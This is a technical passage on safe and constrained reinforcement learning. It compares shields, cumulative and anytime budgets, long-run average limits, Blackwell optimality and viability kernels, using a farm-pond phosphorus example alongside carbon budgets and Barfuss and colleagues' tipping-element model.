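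With a shield that looked five steps ahead and no retraining, the two agents obeyed every rule whose violations always come from very recent actions. In *Assault*, the gun overheats only if the player keeps firing, and holding fire one frame earlier prevents it. But one agent broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, with or without the shield, and the other broke 21. In *Bowling*, the player breaks a rule by missing all the pins, which happens hundreds of frames after the throw. Looking that far ahead is impractical because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With 18 actions, the most an Atari game has, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five steps and more than 10¹²⁵ of a hundred.

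When this shield finds no safe continuation, it gives control back to the original policy. This does little harm in a video game. On the farm, a 100-step shield of this kind would allow business as usual until step 920 and then force one cut. At step 921 it would find that every continuation crosses the line, and it would return control to a policy that spreads fertiliser at the full rate.

Later shields extend the look-ahead by other means. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned model of the game and uses cost critics to judge what lies beyond the simulated steps, so the look-ahead is only as good as their estimates. It also trains a second policy to keep costs low, and that policy takes over when the shield detects danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) checks whole skills, each lasting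 many steps, and estimates the probability that the agent can complete each one safely.

Model predictive shielding borrows the idea of the terminal set. As *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, the designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. Before allowing an action, the shield simulates the backup policy for N steps from the state the action leads to. If the backup policy brings the system safely to rest, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Because the shield tests only one policy, the computation no longer grows exponentially with the look-ahead. On the farm, the backup policy is to cut as fast as possible, and with N = 250 the shield would intervene at about step 875.

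The agent can still lose opportunities if the backup policy is poor, because the shield rules out every state from which that policy can't recover. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines the recoverable set as the states from which a given policy reaches a known safe region within a given time without leaving the acceptable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) allows for uncertainty about the model and requires only that recovery be very likely. Its method can limit the total risk over all time to ε by giving each step a smaller risk allowance than the one before, so that the allowances add up to no more than ε.

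### Per-step limits and cumulative budgets

So far, the constraint has applied to the level of the stock. In practice, rules often limit what the agent adds, because additions are easier to measure and to assign to someone. There are two obvious ways to write such a rule.

A per-step limit of 1 unit of phosphorus a year lets the farmer carry on as usual forever. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that if the expected cost of each step from 0 to H is at most w, the discounted total is at most w(1 − γᴴ⁺¹)/(1 − γ). Without discounting, that bound becomes w(H + 1), which grows with the horizon and so sets no ceiling on a stock. Nor does a low total rule out one terrible step. Their training method limits the highest cost of any single step in an episode, which makes sense for a robot that must not hit anything. For the farm, that highest cost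 stays at 1 however much phosphorus builds up.

A cumulative budget limits the undiscounted sum of additions, here to 1,000. It is the right kind of limit for a stock that never drains. Unlike a per-step limit, it doesn't allow any constant rate above zero to continue for ever, so a farm that runs for ever has to reduce its additions towards zero. For example, it could add 0.1% of the remaining budget each year, which is 1 unit in the first year and about 0.37 after a thousand years, and the budget would never run out.

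If the budget applies to the expected total, though, low harm in one run can offset high harm in another. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example of a policy that meets an average limit of 25 even though its harm totals 100 in one episode in ten. Similarly, a farmer who tosses a coin to decide whether to add nothing or 2,000 units has an expected total of 1,000 but ruins the pond half the time.

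*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a total budget into a limit for each step, which it recalculates from the remaining budget, the remaining time and other information about the situation. In the simplest version, a farmer with 600 units and 1,200 years left may add half a unit this year. This rule requires knowing when the farm will end, because without an end date, dividing the budget by the time left gives a limit of zero.

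### Carrying the budget in the state

A policy can respond to the remaining budget only if that budget is part of its input. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d and shrinks as the agent incurs costs. If it falls below zero, the agent's objective becomes infinitely bad, so the best policy stays within budget in every run. Because the constraint is now part of the environment, the agent can learn with ordinary methods. In practice the algorithm uses a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one, so the result approaches the guarantee of staying within budget only as the penalty grows.

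McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the strict version directly. An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget B at every step with probability 1:

P(c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every k up to the last step) = 1.

A car's fuel is an example of a running budget. The car can't run on the fuel it has on average, or on fuel it will buy later. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so the running total can fall as well as rise, but the constraint must also hold before the car reaches the filling station.

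Here too the best policy may need to depend on how much of the budget has already been used, and McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy without this memory can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose the farmer has a budget of 1 unit, and the first year's sack adds 1 unit to the pond only if it rains. A second sack is certain to add 1 unit, so the farmer can stay within the budget only by spreading it after a dry year, which requires remembering the weather.

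To find the best policy, McMahan and Zhu list every combination of state and running total that the agent can reach by taking only actions that are certain to stay within budget at that step. They then solve the enlarged problem as an ordinary MDP, which is essential because an action can fit the budget now but leave no way to stay within it later. On the farm with the slow inflow, for example, another unit fits the budget at a total of 920, but the additions that must follow don't. The list stays short if costs come in coarse units, such as whole kilograms. In general the problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because choosing which costs to incur under a strict budget is the same as choosing which items to pack in a bag of limited size. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. Efficient methods exist for a wide range of cases if the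 designer accepts a slight overshoot.

Chance causes a further problem when the limit is on expected cost. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) let an agent take only actions whose lowest achievable future cost fits the remaining budget. Subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs works when outcomes are predictable but fails when they are random. For example, if the remaining budget is 0.5, an action with a 50% chance of costing 1 and a 50% chance of costing nothing is allowed, because its expected cost is 0.5. But if the cost occurs, the budget falls to -0.5 and no further action is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity when outcomes are random.

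*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* offers some evidence on how much it helps to give the agent a running total of its past costs. This total, called the stock in the paper, is undiscounted. The table shows results for a simulated car that has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25 per episode.

| What the agent knows and what the limit covers | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
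|---|---|---|---|
| No running total; limit on average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
| Running total; limit on average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% |
| Running total; limit on the excess over budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| The same, trained for many budgets at once | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |

Giving the agent its running total did not by itself reduce budget overruns. Overruns fell when the constraint also changed, from limiting the average cost to limiting the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget. Under a limit on average cost, an agent can exceed the budget in some episodes and make up for it in others, so it has little reason to use the current episode's running total. Even the strictest version sometimes exceeded the budget.

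### Budgets that grow, reset or multiply

A running budget can still fail to protect a stock if its arithmetic differs from the pond's. Sauté RL keeps a discounted budget. Its update rule, which Brahmanage and Kumar also use in the predictable case, is

new budget = (old budget − cost)/γ.

Dividing by γ lets the same rule apply at every step, but it also makes an unspent budget grow. At γ = 0.99, the budget grows by about 1% per step and doubles every 69 steps. A farmer with a budget of 10 can add 10 units to the pond today, or wait 460 years and add 1,018, which is enough to cross the damage threshold in a single step. The farmer can also add 0.1 units every year forever. The budget then stays at 10, while the stock passes 1,000 after 10,000 years.

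For this reason an undiscounted running total suits a lasting stock better. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* also tested a discounted version, which did substantially worse than all the others. The paper gives two likely reasons: benchmarks measure undiscounted cost, and dividing by γ at every step inflates early costs until the agent has to cope with a huge range of values. Its authors, Moghimi and Ávila Pires, say they have no theory to explain the difference.

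Resetting the budget causes a different error. Vignola and colleagues require the expected cost to stay below d in every training episode, including the early ones when the robot knows little. That is a demanding standard for a robot that starts each episode afresh. But if each episode is a century on the farm and the limit is 50 units, a farmer who uses the full limit each time complies for 20 episodes while the stock reaches 1,000. The next episode allows another 50 units, although the pond has no room for more. McMahan and Zhu criticise a related design in which an episode ends when the agent exceeds its budget. The agent keeps the reward it has already earned, so it has an incentive to finish with an unsafe action that brings a high reward.

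Running budgets can also fail when several agents share one stock. If 20 farms surround the pond and each has a lifetime budget of 100 units, all of them can comply while the pond receives 2,000, because each farm's running total counts only its own units. Dividing the pond's 1,000 units into shares of 50 works until a new farm opens or an existing one splits in two and claims a second share. A common account for all the farms limits the total, but it rewards whoever draws on it first. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) mentions work on computing equilibria in games with anytime constraints. An equilibrium means only that no player gains by changing its own policy alone, so it protects the pond only if the constraint covers the combined total.

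### The carbon budget

Climate policy can use a running budget because the warming caused by carbon dioxide depends mainly on the total amount people have ever emitted, and much less on when they emitted it. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that from the start of 2020 the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes more and have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C, or 400 billion for a two-in-three chance. The budget therefore depends on how much risk people accept as well as on physics.

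Emissions were then about 40 billion tonnes a year. Staying at that level would have met a per-step limit of 40 billion every year but used up the 500 billion budget in twelve and a half years. A straight-line decline from 2020 could have taken 25 years to reach zero within the budget. After five more years at 40 billion, 300 billion would have been left, and the decline would have had to reach zero in 15 years. Power stations and steelworks last for decades, which makes their emissions somewhat like the farm's slow inflow. A plan that looks only a few years ahead can therefore stay on target until the remaining cuts are too steep to carry out.

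Discounting emissions at 1% a year would count a tonne released in 69 years as half a tonne, although it would add about as much to the eventual warming as a tonne released today. If targets started afresh every few years, countries would not have to make up for earlier emissions above their targets. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, and no rule requires the total to fit within the global carbon budget, so the world could exceed the budget even if every country met its target.

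Unlike the phosphorus, some of the carbon dioxide in the air can be removed, at a price. Removal counts as a negative cost, like refuelling. A budget that applies only to the total in 2100 would let the world exceed the limit for decades and remove the excess later. An anytime constraint would forbid that, which matters because ice sheets and coral reefs respond to the temperatures reached in the meantime.

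## Long-run average constraints and a model of environmental collapse

A limit on the long-run average cost needs neither a discount factor nor a last step. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, writes it as

lim sup (1/T) · E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d as T → ∞,

where "lim sup" means the highest level to which the ratio keeps returning, in case it never settles. The measure suits systems that run indefinitely and have no reason to favour one period over another. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* gives the example of a wireless transmitter that uses as little power as possible while keeping its average delay below a limit.

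The leak from the drum of pesticide has no effect on this measure. It causes a loss of 1 only once, so the average over the first n steps is at most 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The same would happen with a loss of a million, or any other finite loss, so even a limit of zero allows the drum. A limit of zero on the discounted sum would have forbidden it.

A loss that recurs at every step counts in full, however late it starts. If the leak leaves the pond permanently without fish, and each year without fish has a cost of 1, the average cost approaches 1 whether D is 10 or 10,000. Business as usual with the phosphorus also has an average cost of 1, whether the cost function measures damage or additions. The discounted limit of 0.1 let the farmer enter the trap at step 688, but an average limit of 0.1 forbids entering it at any fixed step. If the only cost is 1 for each step in the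 trap, the expected average cost equals the probability of ever falling in, so the limit caps that probability at 10%.

This makes the choice of what to count more important. Suppose the pond holds 500 fish and the cost function counts deaths. Killing all of them this year adds 500 once, which gives a long-run average of zero. Killing one fish a year forever, which breeding easily replaces, gives an average of 1. A limit of 0.5 therefore allows the farmer to wipe out the fish but not to kill one a year. If the cost function counts years without fish instead, the same limit forbids wiping them out but allows killing one a year.

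### Why most of the theory has no traps

The long-run average is good for detecting permanent losses, but most of the theory built on it assumes that an agent can't cause one. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) use the idea of a recurrent class to set out several versions of this assumption, some stronger than others. A recurrent class is a group of states that the system never leaves once it is inside, and within which it keeps visiting every state.

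- In a communicating MDP, some policy leads from any state to any other.
- In a unichain MDP, every policy has exactly one recurrent class, so under a given policy the system ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts.
- In a weakly communicating MDP, some policy leads from any state to any other, except for states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy.

The pond fits none of these descriptions if the farmer can keep clear water clear but can't restore it. Under a careful policy, a clear pond stays clear and a green one stays green, which makes two recurrent classes. No policy leads from green to clear, and the clear state isn't one that every policy leaves behind. The only traps that the unichain and weakly communicating assumptions allow are those into which every policy falls sooner or later, and no limit can help with those. (A model with two or more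 recurrent classes under some policy is multichain, although some authors use that word for MDPs in general.)

One reason for the assumption is convenience. If the agent can always get back to the best part of the model, the best long-run average is the same for every starting state. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) explains that without this property the best average may depend on the starting state, and that finding it takes several equations that behave differently.

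The other reason is that learning may be impossible without it. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) gives an example called "Heaven and hell". An agent chooses between two actions, each of which leads to a state it can never leave. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none. The agent knows all this except which action leads to which state. Whatever it does, it has an even chance of ending up in the state with no reward, so after T steps its expected regret, meaning its shortfall against the best policy, is at least T/2. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes the general point that an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

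Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall goes to zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that most methods with such guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Both that paper and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* let the agent consult an adviser. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a milder assumption, recoverability, under which an agent can regain most of the value by switching to the best policy at any time. A ruined pond violates this assumption too, because no policy can then regain most of the value.

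These assumptions rule out permanent harm, which is the kind an average limit handles best. If the agent can undo everything, every mistake is a temporary loss, and temporary losses average to zero over the long run. The designer may also be unable to check whether the assumptions hold. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that deciding whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard even when the whole model is known. The farmer has a simpler problem, because the direct way to test whether the pond recovers from algae is to let algae in, which could damage the pond permanently.

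Recent papers have weakened the assumption without dropping it. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) replaces ergodicity, the strongest version, with the unichain condition, which allows states that the system visits for a while and then leaves for good. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, go further for problems with a cost limit. They prove that if the problem is feasible, some penalty weight gives the penalised problem the same best value as the constrained one. In a unichain model this follows from standard results, because the shares of time that policies can spend on each state and action form a convex set. In a weakly communicating model the set may have gaps, but they show that the gaps lie only on its boundary and do not affect the result. They leave the multichain case open. Their proof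 relies on a policy that joins all the lasting states into one recurrent class, and such a policy may not exist if the model has an avoidable trap.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* keeps the weakly communicating assumption and adds another, that some optimal policy has the same average reward and cost from every starting state. Under these assumptions, it gives an efficient algorithm whose total excess cost after T steps grows roughly as √T. The average excess therefore falls towards zero, as the constraint requires. But √T grows without limit, and is ten times larger after a hundred million steps than after a million. This hardly matters for a transmitter's delays, but if the excess is phosphorus that never drains, the guarantee allows any amount to build up eventually.

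*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) and *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* cover models with traps, but their methods maximise an average reward with no separate limit on cost.

### Blackwell optimality

Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that anything an agent gains in finite time does not affect the average. Finite losses don't affect it either, so the average can't distinguish a policy that buries the drum from one that doesn't. In 1962 the American statistician David Blackwell proposed a criterion that does distinguish them. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some number below 1, it is the best policy for every discount factor between that number and 1.

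Suppose burying the drum earns 0.5 in reward now and loses 1 when the drum leaks at step D. The long-run average reward is zero whether or not the drum is buried. The discounted value of burying it is 0.5 − γᴰ, which is negative when γ is above a threshold. The threshold is about 0.997 for D = 230 and about 0.99993 for D = 10,000. It is below 1 for every D, so the Blackwell-optimal policy never buries the drum.

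Every finite MDP has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy. For a fixed policy that depends only on the state, the discounted value is a ratio of polynomials in γ. The difference between two such policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials, so unless it is always zero, it changes sign only a finite number of times. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies of this kind, there is a last sign change among all pairs, and the same policy stays best from there up to 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes this result as dividing the discount factors from 0 to 1 into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy. The robot that preferred pushing against the end of the line to walking to its goal is an example, with its last boundary at about 0.92.

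To use this result, a designer has to know how close to 1 the discount factor must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite MDP has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which any policy that is best under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. They also show how to calculate a safe value from the rewards and probabilities in the model. They assume nothing about which states lead where, so the result holds for models with traps. But the designer has to know a lot in advance. In the drum example, a longer delay needs a higher discount factor. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) examines whether a Blackwell optimal policy even exists when the transition probabilities are themselves uncertain, along with an approximate version of the criterion.

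But Blackwell optimality only ranks policies, so it doesn't turn the average into a good limit. If burying the drum earned 1.5 instead of 0.5, the Blackwell-optimal policy would bury it, as the optimal policy under a penalty would. One could try to turn the idea into a limit by requiring the discounted cost to stay below d for every γ close to 1. If costs are never negative, the discounted total rises towards the undiscounted sum as γ approaches 1, so this requirement is equivalent to a limit on the undiscounted sum over all time. It forbids burying the drum if d is below 1, but it also forbids any cost that recurs for ever, however small.

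The finer ranking of policies that Arthur Veinott introduced in 1969 is a better model for a limit. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that for γ close to 1, a policy's discounted value is roughly its average divided by 1 − γ, plus a fixed amount called the bias, which captures temporary gains and losses. Veinott's method compares averages first and uses the bias to break ties. A designer could set one limit on the average cost and another on the bias. The drum would have an average of 0 and a bias of 1, so the second limit could rule it out.

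### Limits that look wrong from a later state

Where there are traps, a policy chosen to meet a limit on the expected average can also call for odd actions along the way. In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it reaches, which is Bellman's principle. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that this principle can fail under a constraint. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) restates Haviv's example with numbers.

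The process starts in state x, and the limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%. With probability one half, the process enters a group of states where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a leads to a group of states that pays $10 per step, and action b leads to one that pays $20 per step but spends 10% of its time in bad states. None of these groups has an exit. If the agent chooses b, the expected share calculated from x is half of 20% plus half of 10%, or 15%. This exceeds the limit, so the only feasible policy chooses a. An agent that started at y could choose b, since 10% is within the limit. The agent that arrives from x has to accept half the income because the limit still counts the bad states on the branch it didn't enter.

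Chong and colleagues reply that part of the agent's 12.5% limit is already used up by the time it reaches y. The agent had a 50% chance of spending 20% of its time in bad states, which accounts for 10 percentage points. That leaves 2.5 points for the other 50% chance, so the limit at y is 5%, and the original policy is still the best one under that limit. Bellman's principle still holds if the limit may change from state to state.

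They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and their own example, "squander or save", gives a stronger reason for doubt. A person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time, in expectation, and has a tiny chance ε of winning the lottery. Without a win, the person lives carefully and is broke 20% of the time. After a win, the person can save the money or squander it, and squandering it breaks the 30% limit from then on. But if ε is one in a thousand, even being broke all the time after a win would raise the expected share only from 20% to about 20.1%, so the best policy is to squander the winnings. Haviv's agent was too cautious at y, whereas this one deliberately breaks the limit, and the adjusted limit after a win is so loose that it allows anything.

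The same thing can happen to the pond. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a buyer will offer a high price for a crop that ruins the pond for good, and that a ruined pond has a cost of 1 per step. The policy "accept if the buyer comes" has an expected average cost of 0.05, so it meets a limit of 0.1. But if the buyer comes, following the policy is certain to ruin the pond permanently. Spending an allowance also means something different here than in a carbon budget. A country that has used up half its carbon budget has put that carbon into the air. In Haviv's example, the agent at y has done no harm, and its allowance was used up by an outcome that could have happened but didn't.

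Haviv's remedy is a sample-path constraint, which requires the average cost to stay within the limit in every run (strictly, with probability 1). It rules out squandering the winnings and accepting the buyer's offer. But in Haviv's example it rules out every policy, because half of all runs have a 20% share whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest applying the limit only to outcomes that the agent's decisions affect, which would allow the agent at y to choose b.

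Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had already found another reason to set limits on each run. With a limit on the expected average, there may be no optimal or nearly optimal policy that uses the same rule at every step. Suppose, for example, that a clear pond earns 0.5 a year and does no damage, a ruined one earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage a year, and expected average damage is limited to 0.1. If the farmer's rule gives any fixed chance of ruining the pond each year, ruin is eventually certain and the average damage is 1. The only fixed rule that meets the limit is never to ruin the pond, which earns 0.5. But a farmer who draws lots once, in the first year, and ruins the pond with probability 10% meets the limit and earns 0.55 on average. A sample-path limit rules out this draw, because any run in which the pond is ruined would exceed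 it. Their *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) shows that, in models with traps, if any policy meets a sample-path limit, some fixed rule also meets it and comes as close to the best reward as the designer likes. A sample-path limit on the average still doesn't prevent finite losses, because they don't change the long-run average.

Constraints on variance can cause the same problem as constraints on averages. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, describe an agent with a limit on the variance of its total cost. After a lucky first stage, the agent deliberately incurs a loss so that its total cost is the same as after an unlucky one. Their method chooses each action together with a risk allowance for each possible next state, so that these allowances together stay within the current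 one.

### Two states and two policies

*When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) uses a model small enough to compare discounting, averages and safe states exactly. A tipping element is a part of the environment, such as an ice sheet or a fish stock, that can shift into a very different condition under too much pressure. In the model, the environment is either prosperous or degraded, and at each step a single agent puts high or low pressure on it.

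In the prosperous state, low pressure yields a reward r_l and keeps the environment prosperous. High pressure triggers a collapse with probability δ. It yields r_h, which is usually more than r_l, if there is no collapse, and nothing if there is one. The degraded state yields no reward. In that state, the environment recovers with probability ρ at each step under low pressure and cannot recover under high pressure.

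Barfuss and colleagues compare a risky policy, which applies high pressure when the environment is prosperous, with a cautious one, which always applies low pressure. Both apply low pressure when the environment is degraded, because high pressure would trap the agent in that state forever without reward. The authors measure a policy by its discounted reward divided by the sum of the discount weights, so a steady reward of 1 is worth 1 at any discount factor γ. At γ = 1 the measure becomes the long-run average.

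They judge each policy in three ways:

- A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.
- It is sustainable if every state that the agent eventually visits has a value of at least r_min, a minimum that society chooses.
- It is safe if every state that the agent eventually visits lies in the safe operating space, which here is just the prosperous state.

The definition of "sustainable" follows the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report for the United Nations, which described development that meets present needs without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. "Safe" is the same as a long-run average constraint with a limit of zero on time spent degraded. Like the average, it does not count any period of degradation that ends, because its definition uses the word "eventually".

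The value of the cautious policy from the prosperous state is simply r_l. For the risky policy, write V(p) and V(d) for the values of the two states. With probability 1 − δ, the agent receives r_h and the environment stays prosperous, and with probability δ, it collapses:

V(p) = (1 − δ)[(1 − γ)r_h + γV(p)] + δγV(d).

From the degraded state, the environment recovers with probability ρ and otherwise stays as it is:

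V(d) = ργV(p) + (1 − ρ)γV(d).

The second equation gives V(d) = ργV(p)/(1 − (1 − ρ)γ). Putting this into the first and simplifying gives

V(p) = r_h(1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ)/(1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ).

Suppose the collapse probability is 2% per step, there is no recovery, r_h = 1 and r_l = 0.5. At γ = 0.95 the risky policy is worth 0.71, well above the cautious policy's 0.5. At γ = 0.99 it is worth only 0.33. The two policies tie at γ ≈ 0.98, where the effective horizon is 49 steps, almost the same as the average of 50 steps until collapse under the risky policy. An agent with a shorter horizon gives the collapse too little weight to avoid it.

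### Adding a cost limit to the model

Barfuss and colleagues have no separate cost, but it is easy to add one. Charge 1 for each step in the degraded state and normalise the discounted sum in the same way as the reward. Starting from the prosperous state, the risky policy then has a cost of

δγ/(1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ),

which is the discounted share of time that the environment spends degraded. The table compares the case without recovery to one where a degraded environment has a 10% chance of recovering at each step.

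| Discount factor | Value, no recovery | Time degraded, no recovery | Value, ρ = 0.1 | Time degraded, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 28% | 0.87 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 66% | 0.83 | 15% |
| 1 (long-run average) | 0 | 100% | 0.82 | 17% |

Without recovery, a limit of 30% allows the risky policy at γ = 0.95 and forbids it at γ = 0.99, although the environment is certain to collapse for good in both cases. The long-run average is 100%, so any lower limit rules the policy out.

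The average time degraded would also be 100% if the collapse probability were one in a billion, and the risky policy would still be worth 0, even though prosperity would last a billion steps on average. Welfare economists similarly complain that long-run averages neglect the present. If the agent applies high pressure in the prosperous state with even a tiny fixed probability, collapse is eventually certain, so the average time degraded jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as that probability rises above zero. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make learning inefficient for methods that improve a policy by small changes.

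If the environment can recover, the long-run average no longer protects it. The risky policy is worth 0.82 without discounting, so it still beats caution, and it is sustainable if r_min is at most 0.82. But it isn't safe, because the environment keeps collapsing, prospering for about 50 steps at a time and then staying degraded for about 10. An average limit of 20% allows this cycle. The conflict between optimal and safe therefore doesn't come from discounting alone, and Barfuss and colleagues find that all eight combinations of optimal or not, sustainable or not, and safe or not still occur at γ = 1.

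"Sustainable" can be a weak standard in this model. With a recovery probability of 10%, γ = 0.95 and r_min = 0.3, the degraded state has a value of 0.57, so it counts as acceptable even though the people living through it receive nothing until it ends. Its value comes entirely from the prosperity expected afterwards. At γ = 0.8 the value falls to 0.26, and the same policy is no longer sustainable. Looking further ahead can thus make a collapse more acceptable, provided that the environment recovers. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles weak sustainability, the view that enough gain of one kind can make up for a loss of another.

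A safe policy may also fail the sustainability test. If r_min is 0.7 and the cautious policy yields 0.5, it keeps the environment prosperous but leaves people with too little. A policy can be both safe and sustainable only if low pressure yields at least r_min.

### The whole range of parameters, and three real cases

To see how often the criteria conflict, Barfuss and colleagues varied all five quantities in the model (δ, ρ, γ and the ratios of r_l and r_min to r_h) evenly between 0 and 1. The most common outcome was a risky policy that is neither optimal, sustainable nor safe, followed by a cautious policy that is all three. The criteria agree in these two outcomes, which together made up about 45% of the total. The third most common outcome, and the most common one in which the criteria disagree, was a risky policy that is optimal but neither sustainable nor safe.

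They conclude that blindly maximising welfare around a tipping element has a significant chance of ending badly. In the model, this can happen over a wide range of parameter values, but the percentages are little guide to how often it happens in the world. When the parameters vary evenly, half of all cases have a collapse probability above 50% per step, and half have a discount factor below 0.5. If a step is a year, few real environments are that likely to collapse, and few governments discount the future that heavily.

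Their rough estimates for climate, fisheries and farmland are more informative. For the climate, they assume that business as usual would trigger a collapse within 30 to 50 years and that recovery would take many thousands of years, so ρ is close to zero. For fisheries, they assume 20 years to collapse, roughly how long Baltic cod stayed abundant after 1970, and 50 years to recover. For farmland, they assume about 100 years to degrade, based on the western Australian wheatbelt, and 300 to recover. The next table applies the formula for the risky policy to these times, with r_h = 1 and a value of 0.5 for caution. It includes two collapse times for the climate because the result depends on which one is used.

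| Case | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, collapse in 20 years | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Climate, collapse in 50 years | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Fisheries | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Farmland | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Barfuss and colleagues reach similar conclusions when they also vary the other quantities, with discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99 and a cautious reward from 30% to 70% of the risky one. If a climate collapse would come within about 20 years, all three criteria favour caution. If it would take 50 years or more, maximising discounted welfare is likely to favour the risky policy, which is neither sustainable nor safe. A discounting agent therefore has less reason to prevent a slower collapse, even though there is more time to do so. For farmland, maximising welfare very probably favours the risky policy. For fisheries, the result depends on the values chosen,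 and Barfuss and colleagues add that fishers whose stock has collapsed can't wait for it to recover and have to leave.

Without discounting, the cautious policy is optimal in every row, but only because its reward is 0.5. If its reward were 0.2, the risky policy would be optimal for fisheries and farmland even on the long-run average, and the environment would be degraded in the long run about 70% of the time for fisheries and 75% for farmland.

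Barfuss and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and say that treating the climate, which has many interacting tipping elements, as a single one is a huge simplification. The model also assumes that the agent knows δ and can see which state the environment is in, but nobody knows exactly how close an ice sheet is to collapse. Barfuss and colleagues suggest maximising welfare only among policies that are both safe and sustainable, which would make the model a constrained MDP. This constraint is easy to satisfy in their model because one of the two states is safe by definition and low pressure always keeps the environment there.

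## Safe sets and the states from which safety can last

In Barfuss and colleagues' model, an agent in the safe state can always stay there by keeping the pressure low. Most systems also have states that are acceptable now but lead to unacceptable ones whatever the agent does. For example, a car heading for a wall ten metres away at 100 km/h hasn't crashed, but the driver can no longer prevent it. An agent in such a state can't obey a rule never to leave the safe set, so a designer needs to know which states allow an agent to obey it for ever.

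### Safe, invariant and viable

It is easy to confuse three kinds of set:

- A safe set contains the states that someone has declared acceptable, such as every state with fish in the pond. Drawing it up requires no knowledge of how the system changes.
- An invariant set contains states that the system never leaves under a given policy. It need not be safe. If a green pond never clears, "green" is an invariant set.
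- The viability kernel contains every state from which at least one policy keeps the system in the safe set for ever.

The kernel comes from viability theory, developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, start from a list of acceptable combinations of state and action, because a rule may restrict both. A fishery may need a minimum catch as well as a minimum stock, since closing it would protect the fish but provide no food. They define a viability domain as a group of states where, from each state, some acceptable action keeps the system in the group. The kernel is the viability domain that contains all the others.

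### Removing the states that cannot last

When there are finitely many states, a short algorithm finds the kernel:

1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Remove every state from which all acceptable actions lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

Suppose a bay holds up to 3 tonnes of fish. The stock must stay at 1 tonne or more, and the fishers need to catch at least 1 tonne each year. Stocks of 1 and 2 tonnes don't regrow, but a stock of 3 tonnes regrows by 1. Next year's stock is this year's stock plus regrowth minus the catch.

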